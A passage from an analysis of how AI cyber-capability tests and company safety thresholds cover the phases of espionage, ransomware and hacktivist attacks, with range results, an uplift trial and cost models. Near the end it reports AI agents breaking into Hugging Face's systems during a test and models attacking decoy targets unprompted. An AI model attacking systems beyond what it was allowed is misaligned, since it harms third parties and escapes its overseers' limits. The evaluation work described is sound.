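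These tests combine two skills, finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. Groups that rely on published flaws need only the second skill, while Cl0p needed both. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that most cyber benchmarks measure exploit building and almost none cleanly measure discovery, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026). Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), a lead that is mostly in building exploits.

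This design comes closest to mass exploitation, but it usually ends with one working attack on the tester's own machine. Cl0p's attack had to work on hundreds of servers that the group didn't control, within one weekend. A score that counts only real flaws also leaves out the cost of checking false ones. When Carlini and colleagues searched browser extensions, that checking would have cost five times as much as running the model.

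### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model must work through on its own to reach a goal, such as control of the administrators' accounts. AISI's earlier ranges were The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

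Both ranges begin after the intruder has gained access, and neither has defenders. The models also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Attacking these ranges therefore resembles the work of a ransomware affiliate who has bought access to a small firm that doesn't monitor its network.

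AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and unlike the earlier ranges it has no planted route for the model to find. Britain's NCSC helped review the range's security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The times and costs in the table come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the numbers of runs from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

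| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The two Astra models did original security research and built their own tools, something AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. But the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and one standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

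Zero Energy had automated security software but no team to respond to its alerts. Thesis9 points out that the result therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage. Although a research company is a typical target for spies, the phases in the test are closer to a ransomware affiliate's work than to a spy's. The models only had to take control of the company's research systems. They didn't have to stay hidden, or find and understand any of the research.

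The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from other researchers, also has a separate track for spreading through a network from a first foothold. Testing these stages separately is useful because initial access brokers often do the breaking in and affiliates do the spreading, so a model that is good at only one of these jobs would help only one kind of criminal.

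### Ranges with active defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 2026) put a second AI agent in the network to defend it. While the first agent attacked, the defender hardened machines, watched for intruders and tried to remove them.

| Simulated network | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Two test networks, with 6 and 30 machines | Attacker captured every flag | Attacker captured none against the best defensive strategy |
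| Military intelligence network | All 16 machines lost | None lost |
| Business network | 11 of 13 machines lost | 45% fewer lost, and the attacker progressed a third as fast |

An active defender clearly makes a large difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stealth. Because the defender was also closing weaknesses, even a perfectly silent intruder might have failed. Detection alone wasn't enough to stop the attacker. On the business network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, yet the attacker still took over 11 machines. The smaller model hadn't replaced the stolen passwords, and it had locked itself out.

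The attacks on the two test networks lasted an hour each, so they are weak evidence of whether an attacker could keep access for five years. The study dates from April 2026, before the Astra models, and nobody has published a comparable result for those models. AI attackers and defenders could both have improved since then, but an organisation without an AI defender would face the stronger attackers without benefiting from the better defenders.

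### RAND's trial with 157 people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people AI and compare them with others without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, which AISI commissioned RAND to run. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting flaws. The challenges formed three complete attack chains. RAND randomly chose half the participants to have access to models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

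RAND was interested in attackers below expert level, and it compared novices with technically skilled participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

| Difference with AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who completed the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

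Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the gain in novices' speed. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI helped novices, but it doesn't rule out a large effect either. Suppose, for illustration, that each group had 39 novices, and that 20% finished the easiest chain in the group without AI and 38% in the group with it. The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 38.

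The speed figures warrant extra caution because they cover only people who finished. If AI enabled some slower participants to finish, the two groups of finishers were not comparable, even though RAND assigned people at random.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. The researchers think it gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every task. Refusals also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had a model refuse at least one request, and about a fifth of the whole group needed three or more follow-ups after a refusal.

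The trial is relevant to a threat model in which an unskilled or moderately skilled person uses a commercial chatbot with its safeguards on. This person could be a hacktivist who wants to do more than flood websites, or one of the affiliates whom LockBit's administrator labelled "newbie". The trial provides little evidence about state teams or experienced ransomware crews, and none of its challenges involved extortion or publicity.

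The results became outdated within months. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, although the researchers' instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking. They concluded that anyone who could install the program could now do the same. This seems likely, but they didn't run a second trial with novices. One model also used progress that an earlier one had left on a target, which saved time and money.

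### Which phases the tests cover

The table rates how well the tests in this section, and Carlini and colleagues' experiments on stolen data, cover each phase of each attacker's work. "Well" means several tests measure the phase directly. "Thin" means only a few do, or they measure it only in a simplified form. "Not covered" means none of these tests includes the phase, though other tests may. "Minor" means the attacker seldom depends on the phase.

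| Phase | Espionage and pre-positioning | Ransomware | Hacktivism | Mass exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Minor | Not covered | Not covered | Minor |
| Technical research on the target | Thin | Thin | Thin | Thin |
| Finding flaws and building exploits | Well | Well | Minor | Well for one server, thin for hundreds |
| Deceiving people to get in | Not covered | Not covered | Minor | Minor |
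| Moving through the network | Thin, because spies must do it quietly | Well without defenders, thin with them | Minor | Minor |
| Staying undetected | Thin for hours, not covered for months or years | Thin | Minor | Minor |
| Copying data | Thin | Thin | Thin | Thin |
| Causing damage | Thin | Not covered | Thin | Minor |
| Sorting stolen data | Thin | Thin | Thin | Thin |
| Negotiating a ransom | Minor | Not covered | Minor | Not covered |
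| Gaining publicity | Minor | Minor | Not covered | Minor |

The best-tested phases are the ones that matter most to mass exploiters and to ransomware crews attacking poorly defended firms. The tests cover almost nothing that hacktivist groups like NoName057(16) do now, though they cover some of what such groups might do next. The most important gaps in testing are in espionage, because long-term access and triage can both take a lot of labour.

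Some of these gaps would be easier to fill than others. A tester can hide a few important documents among thousands of dull ones and count how many a model finds. Five years of undetected access would be much harder to simulate, and so would publicity, which depends on how real journalists and readers react.

### Why a solved test isn't a saving

Even where coverage is good, a success rate doesn't show how much money an attacker would save. Both Astra models had perfect scores on Zero Energy, yet the older one cost two and a half times as much to run. Measuring a saving also requires a baseline. Some news reports compared the newer model's fastest run, just over five hours, with the five months AISI took to create the range. But Thesis9 notes that this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to build it, not an AI attacker's time with a human's. According to Zorz, AISI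 also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Tests without defenders can also understate the cost of a successful intrusion. Suppose an affiliate buys access for $439, the average price in 2026, and a model then takes over the network for $168. If nobody catches it, each successful intrusion costs $607. If defenders catch nine out of ten attempts and the affiliate has to buy new access each time, each success costs $6,070 on average. LockBit 4.0's affiliates could expect about $2,300 per victim, excluding the large Swiss payment, so they would make money in the first case, before the cost of extortion, but lose money in the second.

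A ransomware affiliate can average out failures over many targets, so a model that succeeds six times in ten may be good enough. A spy with one assigned target can't do this, because a single noisy attempt may lead the victim to replace its passwords and search its network. What happens in the four failed attempts therefore matters more to the spy, but the published results of The Last Ones and Zero Energy don't include it.

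### Would one general test be enough?

If the same general ability drives every cyber skill, assessors could run one hard test and skip the rest. There is some evidence that it does. Anthropic didn't train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and thinks its skill in them probably reflects general progress. The Astra models that solved Zero Energy are also general-purpose. Phase-by-phase tests also take a lot of work to build and can quickly become too easy for new models. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

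But models' results have often been uneven. Opus 5 improved at finding flaws but remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, and GPT-5.6 Sol could build pieces of an attack but not a complete one. In the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the smaller model captured no flags when attacking the test networks but defended them as well as Opus 4.6 did. A single score would have misrepresented each of these models. Gemini's scores of 40% and 6.25% are weaker evidence of unevenness because they probably come from only 15 and 16 challenges.

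The unevenness is harder to see in the strongest models because they pass most of their tests. Their skills may have evened out, or the tests may now be too easy to show the differences. A perfect score on Zero Energy is also poor evidence that a model can tell an important diplomatic memo from a routine one.

Differences in attackers' cost profiles matter only if AI reduces the cost of some phases more than others. If it halved the cost of every phase, every attacker would save half. But some bottlenecks don't depend on skill. A more capable model doesn't give a hacktivist group 45,000 followers or make victims believe an extortionist's promise to delete their data.

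## Assessment frameworks: choosing an attacker and ranking what to test

Assessors can't fill all the gaps in testing at once, so they have to choose which attacker to assume and which phase to test next. Some published schemes start by ranking attackers. AI companies' safety policies mostly start with what a model can do, and several never name an attacker.

### Ranking attackers by resources or skill

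RAND's tiers, from OC1 to OC5, rank operations by the resources behind them. They help in deciding how strong a defence has to be, but they don't rank any phase of an operation above another. They are also a poor guide to which attackers gain from AI, since Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the tiers.

The matrix in Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) ranks attackers by skill and distinguishes three ways AI might help them. AI might make them more skilled, let them work on a larger scale, or be part of a tool that someone else builds for them. The table paraphrases part of the matrix.

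| Attacker | What more skill would allow | What more scale would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A complete attack | Discovering that hacking could serve their aims |
| Niche expert, such as a crime group | Attacks on hardened targets | Personalised phishing and other crime in bulk |
| Cybersecurity expert | A long campaign like those of state groups | Finding and prioritising targets |
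| Nation state | New kinds of attack | Far more campaigns at once |

Other rows cover people with no technical skills and an AI model that acts on its own.

The separate column for tools matters most for unskilled attackers. If hacktivists get AI mainly through tools that skilled criminals sell, as Britain's NCSC expected, it would be better to test whether an expert can use the model to build a tool that a novice can run. Giving novices a chatbot doesn't test this.

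However, Irregular's rows describe skill, not purpose. An intelligence service short of analysts would fit under large-scale state campaigns, but nothing in the matrix would lead an assessor to test how well a model reads stolen email.

### What AI companies' thresholds cover

AI companies set thresholds, which are levels of capability or harm that trigger extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of the forum's members, which include most of the large American AI developers. The thresholds typically describe two situations: AI greatly helps people with little expertise, or AI carries out a whole attack by itself.

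The thresholds generally leave out highly skilled state groups. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its highest level also covers a model that helps a well-resourced expert attack hardened targets in new ways. The Frontier Model Forum thinks highly skilled state groups may be able to do the most harm, but suggests that they may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. The claim about norms is hard to reconcile with Volt Typhoon's years inside American infrastructure.

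OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working attacks;
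- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Neither definition names an attacker, but OpenAI links each one to harms that hint at who it might be. For High, it worries about a larger volume of existing attacks, which suggests criminals who attack in bulk. For Critical, it worries about "unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems.

OpenAI tracks only risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A spy who reads a ministry's email for years would be hard to fit into this definition, and a hacktivist who takes a tax website offline would fall far short of it. Pre-positioning for sabotage fits much better. OpenAI takes cost into account in one respect, by counting a harm as new if the same attacker couldn't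 have caused it on that scale, or for that cost, with the tools of 2021.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Its middle cyber tier is unusual in specifying an attacker, "small organizations". The examples for that tier include both long, stealthy campaigns and short, aggressive ones, which is roughly the difference between espionage and ransomware. OpenAI puts influence operations in a separate category, so its cyber tests don't cover the publicity that hacktivists want. It thinks monitoring after release may suit influence operations better than testing beforehand.

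The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage their owners' work, and automated research. It mentions attackers, ranging from small teams to those backed by leading states, only when describing safeguards for those other dangers. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber skills. Its summary for Mythos 5.1 names four tests (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym), which mostly measure how well models find or exploit software flaws.

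The Frontier Model Forum lists Google DeepMind's and Meta's thresholds as of January 2026. A model meets Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. Meta describes three outcomes: a break-in at a well-protected company that is automated from start to finish, the automated discovery and use of critical zero-days in popular software, and widespread losses from fraud.

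| Scheme | Attacker | Phases it favours |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's tiers | Amateurs to leading states, by resources | None |
| Irregular | Novices to states, by skill, plus AI itself | Mostly whole attacks |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not named; bulk attackers implied at High | Finding and exploiting flaws, or whole attacks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Small organisations in the middle tier | The same, with some attention to stealth |
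| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | None in the policy; software flaws in its tests |
| Google DeepMind | Not named | None |
| Meta | Not named; criminals implied | Zero-days, whole break-ins, fraud |

### When a model passes the highest threshold

The evidence a company collects can cover less than its threshold does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating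 system.

That is strong evidence about finding and exploiting flaws, which is all OpenAI's definition of Critical requires, but it leaves long-term stealth and triage untested.

Models also moved through the levels quickly. OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, and the company began planning as if every new model might reach High. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical that September. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had called the Critical threshold "extremely high" and objected to High requiring automation, because AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work.

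Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, though OpenAI still used the existing definition to rate Astra two weeks later. Once several models reach the highest level, such thresholds can't show which one would help a particular attacker most, but tests of separate phases could.

The incident in that headline involved an attacker outside the usual categories. During a cyber test, AI agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later set up decoy targets to see whether other models would do something similar. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of the tests in one setting, while Astra never did. A model that attacks without anyone's permission has no staff to pay and may have no use for a ransom, so an attacker's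 cost profile helps little in assessing it. Testers need to know whether the model stays within limits as well as what it can do.

### Which attacker should come first?

The case for putting states first is that they could do the most damage and, unlike extortionists and hacktivists, might never reveal themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that people would probably notice small-scale misuse before it grew, and that a company could then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for ransomware but weak for espionage, because spies can go unnoticed for years.

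Restricting a commercial model may not slow states much, because they already have experts and can run models on their own computers. But GTG-1002 used a commercial model, and even states can run short of operators and analysts.

Criminals and novices come first if the number of attacks matters more than the severity of each one. A shortage of attackers has protected many small organisations, and AI could end it. Novices and small crews also depend more on products they can buy, so an AI company's safeguards have a better chance of stopping them. Researchers can check predictions about ransomware against payments and victim counts, which they can't do for most espionage.

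The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether to count the combined effect of many novices or the help one attacker gets with a single large attack. Suppose 10,000 novices each attack one firm, 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000. The total harm is $10 million. A state operation with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage has the same expected harm. But OpenAI's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, so only the state operation could reach it. A company that uses such a threshold has partly decided to give the severity of a single attack more weight than the number of attacks.

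The alternative is to test shared bottlenecks, whoever the attacker is. One result can then inform several threat models, even when attribution is uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum recommends something close to this. Its "bottleneck assessments" measure whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five tasks:

- planning an attack;
- finding and exploiting a new zero-day;
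- writing complex malware;
- gaining higher privileges, for example by moving through a network;
- attacking a hardened target without human help.

This seems the most efficient place to start, but the choice of tasks favours work that many attackers share and do before or during a break-in. None of the five deals directly with staying hidden for years, sorting stolen data, getting a ransom paid or attracting publicity. An assessor needs some idea of each attacker's costs to notice these gaps.

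### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Each operation costs 100 units before AI, and the arrows show what each phase costs with AI. "Use of the results" means triage for the spy, extortion for the ransomware crew and publicity for the hacktivist.

| Phase | Cut from AI | Espionage | Ransomware | Hacktivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | 50% | 15 → 7.5 | 5 → 2.5 | 30 → 15 |
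| Tools | 40% | 25 → 15 | 10 → 6 | 10 → 6 |
| Access | 40% | 10 → 6 | 25 → 15 | 20 → 12 |
| Movement | 30% | 10 → 7 | 30 → 21 | 0 → 0 |
| Stealth | 10% | 20 → 18 | 5 → 4.5 | 5 → 4.5 |
| Use of the results | 60% | 20 → 8 | 25 → 10 | 35 → 14 |
| Total | | 100 → 61.5 | 100 → 59 | 100 → 51.5 |
| Saving | | 38.5% | 41% | 48.5% |

Hacktivists save the most, but comparing savings by phase is more useful. The largest saving for all three attackers comes from using the results: 12 units for espionage, 15 for ransomware and 21 for hacktivism. The second-largest saving is on tools for espionage, access for ransomware and targeting for hacktivism.

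The largest remaining cost is different again: stealth for the spy (29% of what is left), movement for the ransomware crew (36%) and targeting for the hacktivist (29%). Assessors can use the savings to see where current AI already helps, and the remaining costs to see which future improvement would help most, since cutting the largest remaining cost by a given percentage would save the most.

The example assumes that AI helps equally with triage, extortion and publicity. This is doubtful, because cheaper content hasn't usually brought influence operations an audience. If AI cuts the hacktivist's publicity costs by only 10% and everything else stays the same, that phase costs 31.5 units instead of 14, and the hacktivist's total saving falls from 48.5% to 31%. The hacktivist then gains the least from AI instead of the most, and publicity replaces targeting as the largest remaining cost.

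### What cost shares leave out

A cheap phase can still be indispensable. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) looks at what happened to phishing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported attacks in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a programme that gave away domain names.

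Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails probably wasn't what limited phishing. The domain names had been free, so they would have had a cost share of zero, yet losing them apparently stopped many attacks. (The two researchers acknowledge that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt AI, and their figures predate today's models.)

The zero for hacktivists' movement through networks is misleading for a different reason. These groups spend nothing on it because they don't attempt it. The formula would therefore show no savings from AI that made movement free, even if that AI let them carry out real leaks. When a phase has a share of zero, assessors should check whether the attacker doesn't need it or can't do it.

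Cost shares also change with the number of victims. Suppose the spy in the example attacks ten targets with the same tools, and every other cost recurs for each target. The total before AI is then 775 units. AI still saves 10 units on tools, or 1.3% of the total, but it now saves 120 units on triage, or 15%. Triage is therefore about 12 times as important to test as tools, whereas the two look almost equally important when there is only one target.

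Attackers can also respond to a bottleneck by avoiding it. Once the ransomware crew uses AI, moving through the network makes up 36% of its costs. If the crew copied Cl0p and stole data only from the server it first broke into, it would avoid that cost and earn more per dollar spent, as long as its income fell by less than 36%. Testing only how well models move through networks would miss this change.

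Finally, an attacker's savings don't measure the harm to victims. If all three attackers spent their savings on more operations, the spy could run 63% more, the crew 69% more and the hacktivist 94% more. Suppose ransomware crews of this kind caused $1 billion of damage a year and hacktivists $10 million. The additional ransomware would cause about $695 million of damage and the additional hacktivism $9.4 million. Espionage is hard to include in this comparison because nobody has a good dollar estimate of the damage from a stolen diplomatic memo.

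### Will attackers use the capability?

An assessor who knows that a model can do a task still knows little about how often attackers will use the model for it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, suggest that assessors describe a specific misuse, estimate how often attackers would choose it, and then estimate the harm.

| Question | Factors to consider |
|---|---|
| Will attackers adopt it? | Lower costs, larger scale, ease of use, ability to evade defences |
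| How much harm would it do? | Who the attackers are and what they want, whether the attack is new, whether more people can now carry it out |

Document triage rates highly on the adoption factors for a spy because it saves labour, lets analysts read more and needn't alert the victim. The additional harm could be serious, since the attackers are capable and well funded, but triage by itself doesn't bring in new attackers or create a new kind of attack.

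Lists like this have limited predictive power. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that AI-written phishing seemed to meet all four adoption criteria, but attackers weren't using it much at the time. They suggest that researchers may have measured the wrong skill, citing Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose.

Their scepticism about phishing also contrasts with the results of Murray and colleagues, whose model of invoice fraud through phishing showed the largest increase in harm. The disagreement is surprising because Swanda worked on both papers. One reason may be that the earlier paper considered only email writing, while the later one modelled the whole fraud and assumed better AI.

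Lukošiūtė and Swanda warn that researchers can spend years on threats that attackers ignore. More than 7,700 papers that cite one famous study discuss altered images that fool AI systems, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the most-studied version of this attack to cause harm. Tests of exploit building are now easier to justify, because Google has reported criminals developing a zero-day attack with AI. The pair's own test also had gaps, since none of its 100 realistic chatbot questions covered getting into a network or moving through it.

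### Ranking tests by what they would settle

Evaluators can also choose tests by how much the results could change an estimate. Murray and colleagues suggest building new benchmarks where they would most reduce uncertainty about risk. Evaluators can do a simple version of this by multiplying each phase's share of the cost by the difference between the highest and lowest plausible savings from AI in that phase.

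Suppose experts think AI could cut the spy's costs by 30% to 50% for tools, 0% to 40% for stealth and 20% to 90% for triage. These ranges are also invented.

| Phase | Share of cost | Range of possible cuts | Effect on total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 25% | 20 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Stealth | 20% | 40 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
| Triage | 20% | 70 percentage points | 14 percentage points |

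Tools account for the largest share of costs, but testing triage would resolve almost three times as much uncertainty as testing tools. A triage test would also be much easier to build than a realistic test of stealth.

The method can also pick a phase that testers can't measure. If AI could save the hacktivist anywhere from 10% to 60% of publicity costs, the total could vary by 17.5 percentage points, more than for any phase in the table. But publicity is hard to simulate, so testers would have to estimate the saving by following real campaigns. The ranges for phases that testers can measure need regular updating. If AI were already known to cut triage costs by 85% to 90%, another test of triage could shift the estimate of the spy's total by only one percentage point, and stealth would be the better phase to test.
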